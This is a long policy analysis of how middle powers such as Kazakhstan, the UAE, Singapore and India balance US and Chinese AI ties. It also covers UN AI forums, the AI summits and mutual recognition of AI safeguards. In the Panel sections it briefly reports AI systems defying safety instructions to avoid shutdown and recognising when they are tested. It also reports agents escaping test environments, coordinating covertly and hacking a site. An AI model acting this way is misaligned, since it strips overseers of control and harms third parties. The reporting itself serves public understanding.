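A multi-aligned state needs something that both sides want. Kazakhstan has minerals, and analysts told RFE/RL (2026) that its government knows it can offer rare earths to both the West and East. The Gulf monarchies have capital and energy, India has a huge market, and Singapore has regulators whom foreign companies trust. In return, these states mostly get chips and cloud services from American companies, cheap models from Chinese ones, and investment from both.

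Selling something protects a state from being cut off only if the buyer would struggle to find it elsewhere. Many countries have cheap electricity, but few could replace a large uranium producer. A state is also safer if it can keep using what it has bought. Downloaded models and delivered chips keep working after a quarrel, although data centres need new chips every few years. A cloud company, however, can end its service the same day.

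### Four strategies for middle powers

The British think tank Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers, states that have real economic or technical strength but cannot match the United States or China in AI.

| Strategy | What the state does | Main risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one part of the AI supply chain | Losing its key company to a foreign buyer, or betting on the wrong technology | Netherlands, Taiwan |
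| Align | Commits to one superpower's technology in return for better access | The superpower changes its priorities | UAE |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with other states | Members fail to coordinate | EU |
| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers and builds the most sensitive systems at home | High costs, and suspicion from every supplier | Singapore, Japan |

Chatham House uses Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a warning about specialising. It now considers the sale a major strategic loss, though many at the time saw it as a vote of confidence in British AI. It advises states that align with a superpower to get the terms in writing, including the conditions under which the superpower may suspend access, and to keep enough expertise at home to leave if they have to.

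Hedging is the strategy closest to multi-alignment. Chatham House thinks it suits only states with deep technical expertise, because they must make American cloud services, Chinese hardware and local models work together. A government can also become dependent on one supplier without noticing, as its data and its engineers' skills gradually adapt to that supplier's products. Chatham House recommends buying only systems that work with competitors' products, and setting aside money and agreeing on a replacement supplier before any dispute.

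Japan, however, is an odd example of hedging. It combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese telecoms and language models, which makes it less dependent on any one company but doesn't put it on both sides.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE gave up some Chinese technology to get American chips. Its leading AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. Under American pressure, G42 sold those investments and agreed to remove the equipment. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

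During President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to invest in data centres in the United States. That November, the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, about a third of its yearly share under the reported agreement. The UAE had removed the Chinese equipment well before it got the chips.

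Chatham House calls the UAE a "valued partner, not a vassal state", because the country used its money and energy resources to get good terms. The UAE has since moved closer to Washington, joining Pax Silica in January 2026 and signing the San Francisco Declaration in November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) presents the declaration as a way to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

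But the UAE kept its ties with China. It joined BRICS in 2024 and still trades heavily with Chinese companies. The American conditions mainly concerned the equipment and investments of the company that would receive the chips. Such conditions are easier to check than a promise of loyalty, and they don't restrict the rest of a country's foreign policy.

### Singapore

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025 and was the only founding member from Southeast Asia. It makes around 10% of the world's chips, according to *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025). Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, told Ang that the country was the kind of "trusted node" Washington wanted, with strong governance, good logistics and advanced data centres. Atreyi Kankanhalli, a computing professor at the same university, thought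 Singapore would gain a say in joint ventures and some protection from future shortages.

China remains Singapore's largest trading partner for goods, and the two governments hold regular talks on digital policy. A month before Singapore signed the declaration, its national AI programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Pax Silica's published terms do not prevent this.

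The San Francisco Declaration, which Singapore also signed, could eventually make such choices harder. According to the Times of Oman, the declaration counts communications systems and digital platforms as critical infrastructure, which the signatories want to protect from "undue access, influence or control". A strict government could take that as a reason to exclude Chinese suppliers. But each government enforces its own rules, so Singapore can decide for itself what counts as undue.

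Neither signature spared Singapore from the US chip licence requirement of November 2026.

### India

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, while it was hosting an AI summit open to every country. It had not taken part in the founding meeting in December, and the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced only in January that it would be invited. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the move as a sign that US-India relations were recovering after a turbulent year.

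*India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) explains why India found the offer attractive. In January 2025, the Biden administration's diffusion rule put India in the middle tier, which limited the chips it could buy. Thirteen months later, Washington was offering to try to give its partners access to the whole AI stack. India needs that access because the government's low-cost computing scheme for developers runs on Nvidia and Google chips. The country has plenty of AI engineers, and some of its companies are among the world's top ten suppliers of electrical equipment for large data centres.

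Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He thinks that if India restricts Chinese companies in AI, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei in telecoms, and not because Washington asked. He also argues that the United States should assure India that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology that India has adopted. Indian companies may prefer cheap Chinese hardware, whatever their government wants. In 2026, India both joined Pax Silica and chaired BRICS, which includes China and Russia.

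### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington on 25 June 2026, and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published that October, found that Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that had also joined WAICO. This fits the "multivector" foreign policy it has followed since independence of building ties with Russia, China, Europe and the United States at the same time. The Belfer Center (2026) calls the country a "hedger".

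Kazakhstan's main asset is uranium. It mined about 40% of the world's supply in 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), and provided 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. It also produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum. A proposed plant would produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and a tungsten mine is planned with American support. Kazakhstan wants to process more of its minerals at home. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), officials said they hoped to make components for batteries and chips, and to attract foreign investment and technology.

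Most of Kazakhstan's advanced AI hardware is American. RUSI reports that both national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and that the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. A planned $10 billion data-centre site in Ekibastuz would use 100,000 AI chips, including some of Nvidia's newest. The two main Kazakh-language models build on open-weight models from the American company Meta.

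China's contribution is more varied. The Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan create another national model, AlemLLM. In August 2026 the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI system for scientific research, and they are working on water management models. The German Marshall Fund's *Russia and China in Central Asia’s Technology Stack* (2025) argues that Chinese digital projects are making the region strategically dependent on Beijing. Kazakhstan may therefore depend on China for many of its digital systems and on the United States for its best chips, which is riskier than having two suppliers for each.

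Kazakhstan also gives the two powers different diplomatic roles. In *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times, Allen Alekeyev argues that the country offers Washington a platform for promoting voluntary safety rules and gives Beijing an institutional presence in Central Asia. On 6 November, Kazakhstan hosted a meeting on AI security with Central Asian leaders and the king of Jordan. Alekeyev thinks a country that can't make the core technology can still influence the rules before they are settled.

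### The draft exclusivity letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the full report, carried by the South African news site TechCentral, officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment and that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with expectations that conflicted with Washington's. They urged countries to "choose deliberately" and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing."

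This is a vague exclusivity condition. Taken literally, it bars only groupings whose expectations conflict with those of Pax Silica. The Times of Central Asia notes that Kazakhstan's official summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to compute, government purchasing or controlled technology, so Kazakhstan could argue that there was no conflict. An unnamed US official took a broader view, telling Reuters "you can't have it both ways" and questioning whether a trusted partner could join an organisation that China had designed to promote a competing vision.

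The draft did not name China. It also had no deadline, no definition of a conflict and no procedure for judging one, according to an analysis summarised in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026). The threatened penalty was exclusion from Pax Silica, the US-led coalition. That would probably matter less to Kazakhstan than losing its export licences, since it was already buying American chips and selling uranium to the United States before the coalition existed. According to the analysis, Washington could use the licences as leverage because Kazakhstan will have to replace its chips every few years. But punishing Kazakhstan could also deprive Pax Silica of a mineral supplier it wants.

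The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington objected to politicizing trade and technology. The Kazakh embassy did not reply to Reuters, and Kazakhstan's government made no public comment on its double membership. Four days after the report, Kazakhstan's academy of sciences signed the research agreement with China. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) described the agreement as a sign that Kazakhstan did not intend to comply, though the academies had presumably been negotiating before the leak.

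A few weeks later, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and that his approach to WAICO was aligned with Beijing's. The Times of Central Asia found no established link between these remarks and the letter. Kazakhstan announced no plan to leave Pax Silica.

Uzbekistan was more direct. ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi Vector Policy in Central Asia* reports that it joined WAICO in July, along with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Uzbekistan does not belong to Pax Silica. On 24 August a presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, told a technology forum in Tashkent that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, while China's open-source models were much cheaper, and said that "we would like to have access to both."

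The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when officials planned to send it. Alekeyev wrote on 9 November that they had not sent it. By early December there was no public evidence that the United States had sent the letter or penalised anyone for joining WAICO. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica, so its absence does not show that Washington was punishing it.

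### Can states in the middle act as brokers?

Some scholars think that states between the two powers can do more than get good deals for themselves. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and flexible loyalties but can't impose rules on others. Her argument starts from the opacity of AI. Even developers can't fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and companies and governments keep much of what they do know secret. Other people must therefore rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, so a state that runs credible ones gains influence over both sides. She describes three mechanisms:

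- **Delay and hedging** means putting off commitments that would be expensive to reverse. Her example is South Korea.
- **Selective alignment** means choosing different partners for different subjects, as Singapore does.
- **Normative intermediation** means describing a problem in terms that rival governments can both accept. Her example is India.

South Korea is the most convincing of the three. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories there. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let the two companies keep supplying those factories without a licence for each shipment. This gave them time to adjust their investments. But the waivers depended on American goodwill, and in August 2025 Washington announced that it would withdraw them, later replacing them with one-year permissions.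 South Korea is also a military ally of the United States, so its treatment may be poor evidence of what a less friendly state could get.

The evidence on Singapore supports a weaker claim than Tran's. Singapore takes part in most of the important discussions, and industry groups have used its AI governance framework, first published in 2019, as a template, which shows that others find its rules useful. But Tran gives no case in which Washington or Beijing accepted a Singaporean audit in place of its own, and the November 2026 chip rule suggests that Washington still wants to do its own checks.

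For India, Tran points to the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, where India shifted the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion. She argues that similar language then spread to other negotiations. India may well have contributed, but it is hard to tell how much, because many developing countries wanted the same language, and so did China. The language didn't help India get chips, since the United States put India in the middle tier 16 months after the summit.

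Tran counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the diffusion rule as partial protection from controls. But Singapore and India, which have kept more distance from Washington, were both in the middle tier. If ambiguity earned better treatment, they should have done at least as well as South Korea, a US treaty ally.

Tran acknowledges that her cases are selective, that the governments may not have planned these strategies, and that a central position does not automatically produce influence. All three countries have signed both Pax Silica declarations, and none is known to have joined WAICO. Her mechanisms are therefore better at explaining how a state can lean towards one side while keeping some freedom than how it can stay in the middle.

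### The case for multi-alignment

The simplest argument for multi-alignment is that it gives a state more choice. Uzbekistan can use a cheap Chinese model for office work and an expensive American one for harder tasks. A second supplier also helps in negotiations, because the first has to offer something better. Washington's improved offer to India is consistent with this, although American chip companies had also lobbied against the old limits.

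A state with two suppliers is also less exposed to sudden policy changes, of which there have been many. A Kazakh expert interviewed by The Times of Central Asia expected problems with American technology sharing and praised China's promise of unrestricted open source. But China has been considering restrictions on its best models, so relying on China alone would be risky too.

Supporters also hope that states with ties to both sides will keep the two AI systems compatible and their governments in contact. In *Experts: Kazakhstan’s AI Balancing Could Challenge Old Logic of Geopolitical Rivalry* (2026), Aida Haidar suggests that AI could make cooperation and compatible technology as important as choosing a side. Kazakhstan has some experience as a go-between and hosted two rounds of talks on Iran's nuclear programme in 2013. As the only member of both Pax Silica and WAICO, it could at least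 tell each what the other was planning on technical standards. But it is not known to have settled any AI dispute between Washington and Beijing so far, and the two can talk directly when they want to.

### The case against

Critics worry most that a country that buys American chips and works closely with Chinese laboratories could leak hardware, know-how or remote access, with or without its government's approval. The fear is reasonable in Central Asia, where traders helped restricted Western goods reach Russia after 2022. Kazakhstan has since tightened its laws on sensitive exports and introduced electronic tracking, according to The Times of Central Asia.

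But barring members from WAICO would be a poor way to prevent leaks. Singapore is in Pax Silica's inner group and outside WAICO, yet American officials still worry about chips passing through it. The danger also varies by project. A data centre full of Nvidia's newest chips needs strict supervision, while a uranium mine gives China little access to American technology. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, was asked in January 2026 about countries with close ties to China, such as Kazakhstan. He said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity" and recommended an approach of "trust but verify".

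Another objection is that multi-alignment rewards opportunism. If Kazakhstan gets the same benefits as the UAE without giving up anything Chinese, the UAE has less reason to keep its promises, and the next country will offer less. In Nordhaus's theory, a club can't last if outsiders get its benefits without meeting its obligations. For now, this objection applies more to chip deals than to Pax Silica, which requires almost nothing of its members and offers few benefits. It would become more serious for Pax Silica if members started sharing sensitive technology or paying extra to avoid Chinese suppliers.

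The hardest objection to answer is that multi-alignment lasts only while the great powers allow it. South Korea's waivers and Kazakhstan's chips both depend on American licences, and China could likewise withhold rare earths or future models. The analyst Rui Ma, quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, thinks American pressure could backfire on Washington, because alliances are not permanent and other countries are watching how it uses its power over supply chains. That risk may make American officials hesitate, but it would do little to help a government whose data centres had stopped receiving chips.

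Multi-alignment is therefore most secure for states that are hard to replace, and for technology that a supplier can't take back. Kazakhstan can probably go on selling uranium to American power companies and using Chinese open-weight models for years. Its planned data centre is more vulnerable. If Washington ever insists that Kazakhstan choose a side, it is more likely to succeed by attaching conditions to the centre's chips, as it did with G42, than by sending a letter about membership.

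## What can forums open to every state achieve?

Forums open to every state have given governments a shared account of the evidence on AI and regular meetings to discuss it, but no binding rules. The United Nations created two of these forums in 2025, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A separate series of AI summits began in 2023. The best argument for these forums is that most countries have little say over AI anywhere else. Their biggest difficulty is that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes a UN role in governing AI.

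### Resolution 79/325

UN members first promised the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology. The General Assembly set the bodies' terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote that August.

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Its subjects include safety, human rights, open-source models, the compatibility of national rules, and help for countries short of skills and computing power. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. Governments don't have to negotiate a joint declaration, which makes the meeting easier to organize but means that it produces no commitments from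 them.

The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger and assess the evidence on reducing it, but can't tell governments what to do. The Panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, defend this limit, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

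The resolution restricts both bodies to "the non-military domain", so they can't take up autonomous weapons, though António Guterres called for controls on them when he opened the first Dialogue. The Security Council can discuss military matters. In September 2026, France used its presidency to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the Council has only 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a decision.

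Neither body has a secure future. The resolution provides for UN support "within existing resources" and invites donations. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) lists lack of money, US-China rivalry and weak enforcement as their three main problems. UN members can decide whether to continue either body when they review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

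### Choosing the experts

The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. He has to balance regions, genders and levels of technological development. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, UN staff can't serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and Iran, Israel, Russia and the UAE have one each.

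Appointments of this kind often pass without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded one. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members didn't vote. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. The American representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

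The United States had taken the same position at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the US as the only country to object. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China backed a global framework and warned against "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Kratsios made much the same argument to the Security Council a year later.

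In its objection, the United States exaggerates what the two bodies can do, since neither can regulate anything. But governments often base later rules on non-binding language they have already agreed on, so a government that opposes global rules has some reason to object early. The vote had little practical effect on the Panel. Its two American members don't represent their government, so they can serve regardless of its position.

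### The first Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* notes that the co-chairs' summary counts more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about economic growth and spreading the use of AI. The US presence was small, though some accounts describe the country as absent.

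The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. In the version given by the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" on four points:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it well.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and technology.
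- Developers and governments should protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

Almost any government could accept these points, and none commits a state to do anything. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

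Agreement on human rights may be weaker than the summary implies. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared governments' statements and found that those from Japan, Turkey, and the Group of 77 and China didn't mention human rights, while those from the EU, Australia and Uruguay did so explicitly. The difference doesn't match the divide between democracies and autocracies, since Japan is a democracy, and Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in the February debate. Leaving human rights out of a statement also isn't the same as opposing them, because every UN member accepted a resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects.

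In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. According to EJIL: Talk!, access to technology is the subject on which the Dialogue is most likely to produce real commitments. Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that this emphasis treats more AI as good in itself and distracts from the question of who profits when poor countries adopt an unreliable technology.

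At the meeting, Guterres suggested a child safety pledge, and Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that different countries can read. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours the Costa Rican proposal because its measures are technical enough to survive political tension. It also supports the plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator, but accepts that this can't constrain the United States or China.

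### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report a week before the Dialogue, and its first full report is due in 2027. The Panel found that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or control it. One study it cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. There is no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that an agent will obey its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy.

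The experts also examined harms that have already happened. They linked severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforce whatever users believe, and they reported that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are spreading.

The Panel's most important finding for countries that buy AI may be that most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt, so access won't help them much without trained people and working institutions. The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

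Little in the Panel's report was new to specialists, and some of it was already old. Its figures for the American and Chinese shares of computing power, for example, match an Epoch AI count from May 2025. The report was new in that experts from China, Russia, Iran and the United States all put their names to it, although the members claim only "broad" agreement and didn't have to endorse every point. A government will find it harder to dismiss a warning about losing control of AI as a rival's propaganda if its own scientists helped write it.

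The Panel can also work fairly quickly. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By September the Panel had described the incident in a brief on AI agents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A government without its own AI specialists could read about it from a source other than the company responsible.

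### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are held outside the UN. The host government chooses the theme and the guests, and each state decides whether to sign the declaration. The declarations are not legally binding.

| Summit | Who signed | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify the risks of frontier AI together and base policies on them |
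| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 and the EU a ministerial statement; China signed neither | Link national AI safety institutes and propose thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and narrow digital divides |
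| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China | Widen access to AI and share tools and knowledge voluntarily |

The promises about dangerous AI got weaker as more states signed. At Seoul, ministers said they would develop proposals for risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none. The most specific promise in the summit series came from 16 companies at Seoul, including China's Zhipu AI. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

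This fits the trade-off between breadth and depth, but other things also changed. France and India wanted to talk about investment and development, and President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because it thought the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't go far enough on national security. A declaration with less substance can therefore lose signatures as well as gain them. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

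### The case for universal forums

The UN's main advantage is legitimacy. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* explains that, for many of the countries behind the Dialogue, the UN is the only platform on which every state can help shape the rules. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* quotes a World Economic Forum finding that 118 countries belong to no significant international AI initiative. That number comes from a 2024 UN count of seven initiatives, and it must be lower now that WAICO and the New Delhi declaration exist. But a country can sign a declaration that someone else drafted without having a say in it.

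Legitimacy also has practical value because a government is more likely to adopt a standard that it helped to write. But forums with wide membership usually reach shallower agreements, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that the researcher Bella Wilkinson argued at the New Delhi summit that universal consensus is out of reach in the current political climate, though coalitions can still agree on particular issues.

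### The charge that they only talk

Aneja and Gupta write that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue". Researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms it discussed, so in their view the world needs action more than further conversation. They want mandatory disclosures from frontier AI companies and enforceable red lines. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include specific prohibitions in their summary, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. The four points of convergence include none of these prohibitions. The South Centre (2026), which represents developing countries, made a more basic request for money and measurable progress.

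Aneja and Gupta also point out that participants said little about AI in war or domestic surveillance. The resolution rules out discussion of AI in war, but not of surveillance. Many governments use AI to watch their own citizens, and it is hard to criticise them for it in a forum that depends on all of them continuing to attend.

The charge is largely right about rules. The UN can't require a developer to open its laboratory, and PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China is keen to let a multilateral body into its labs. It adds that nuclear inspection looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work. But the United States itself proposed that agency.

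### Facts and contacts as a product

Defenders reply that shared facts and regular contacts are worth having even if they don't lead to a treaty. In Tech Policy Press's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a co-leader of the Dialogue's safety session argues that one measure of success is a shared commitment to building scientific consensus. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* describes meetings between experts from different countries as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, but warns that badly run ones can do harm.

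Climate policy gives this reply some support. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed a climate convention two years later. The science helped governments negotiate but didn't make them act, and emissions rose for decades. Governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The AI Panel's experts, by contrast, control their own text, so no government can weaken it, but no government has endorsed it either.

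The evidence that contacts are valuable is weaker. The Bletchley summit led to a shared scientific report and helped start a network of national safety institutes, both of which outlasted the meeting. The UN Dialogue has met only once. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which experts saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. The experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues.

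The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a harder test. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities. Another list like the one from Geneva would strengthen the critics' case. Agreement on what counts as an AI incident and what to report about one would be modest but useful, and governments could start applying it without waiting for the United States.

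## How can states with different laws accept one another's AI safeguards?

Governments can accept one another's AI safeguards without having the same laws if they compare how well each country's rules protect people from one particular harm. Drug regulators already work this way. AI regulators have barely started, mostly because there is little evidence of how well AI rules work. Technical standards, company reports and joint tests of models could supply some of that evidence, but China participates fully only in the standards.

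### Four steps to functional equivalence

Functional equivalence is the judgement that two different rules provide the same protection, so each side can accept the other's. Trade law already uses this idea. A World Trade Organization agreement from the 1990s requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's product rules if those rules meet the same objectives as their own.

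Two governments can reach that judgement in four steps:

1. Name the harm, narrowly enough that both would recognise a case of it. "Unfair AI" is too broad. A hiring tool that rejects women more often than equally qualified men is specific enough.
2. State the protection they want, such as finding the bias before an employer uses the tool.
3. Compare the evidence that each country's rules deliver that protection, including test results, inspection records and complaints.
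4. Decide what to accept, which may be a whole set of rules or only a test report.

The European Union and the United States can rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories instead of sending their own staff, even though they have different drug laws and approve medicines separately. They began evaluating each other's inspection systems in 2014, and by 2019 the US regulator had assessed the agencies of all 28 countries then in the EU. Even this limited agreement took five years between friendly governments that had experienced inspectors and largely agreed on what a safe factory looks like.

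Privacy law shows how demanding a comparison of safeguards can be. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Its highest court ruled in 2015 that this protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own but need not be identical. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, is therefore a little unfair when it argues that the test requires identical laws and should instead require the same outcome. But the study counts only 16 adequacy decisions, so comparing outcomes doesn't guarantee quick agreement.

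### A hiring tool in Singapore and Germany

Suppose a company in Singapore makes software that ranks job applicants, and a German employer wants to use it. Singapore belongs to ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024. Under the guide, as Turobov and colleagues quote it, organisations that deploy AI "should have safeguards in place" against making discrimination worse. They should also disclose when AI plays a part in a decision.

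The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. The developer must check its data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But developers of hiring software normally assess their own compliance before selling it, so the EU also relies heavily on what companies report about themselves.

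| Protection wanted | ASEAN guide | EU AI Act | What a German regulator could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find bias before use | Recommends safeguards | Requires checks on data and risks | The company's testing method |
| Tell applicants about the AI | Recommends disclosure | Requires disclosure | The same notice, if it covers what EU law requires |
| Help applicants who suffer discrimination | Creates no legal right | Lets people complain to a regulator and, in many cases, demand an explanation | Nothing from the guide |

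A good test result in Singapore may not hold in Germany. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications, hiring software might shortlist 300 men and 285 women in Singapore, making the women's success rate 95% of the men's. With German applicants, it might shortlist 300 men and 210 women, or 70%, perhaps because it penalises long parental leave. US regulators have traditionally treated a figure below 80% as a warning sign. The German regulator could therefore accept the company's test method but would need the company to repeat the test on German applications. The regulator would also have to decide how large a gap matters, because the EU's AI Act sets no pass mark.

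Safeguards stop being equivalent when an applicant wants a remedy, because a voluntary guide can't force a company to provide one. National law may do so. Singapore's parliament passed a law against workplace discrimination in 2025, while other ASEAN members have different laws and courts. The German regulator would therefore do better to compare Germany with Singapore than the EU with ASEAN.

The third step is the hardest in practice because there is little public evidence of how many companies follow ASEAN's guide or whether it reduces bias. The EU has little evidence either. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. For now, a regulator comparing the two would have to rely mostly on their stated aims.

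### What 327 documents can show

Turobov and colleagues argue that much of the world already practises functional equivalence. They collected policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024 from the websites of four groupings: 72 from APEC (a forum of 21 Pacific economies), 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. They wanted to cover bodies with mainly non-Western members, after an earlier study of the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO.

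A language model first sorted the text by theme. Researchers checked the quotations and developed the final themes by hand. They then mapped which groupings shared which themes, counting a theme for a grouping only if that grouping had mentioned it at least eight times.

All four groupings shared ten themes, including the digital economy, education, work, gender equality and climate policy. Three of the four shared another five, including data governance, cybersecurity and AI ethics. "AI risks", another of the study's themes, is on neither list. The groupings therefore agree more about what they want AI to do for their economies and societies than about the subjects closest to safeguards.

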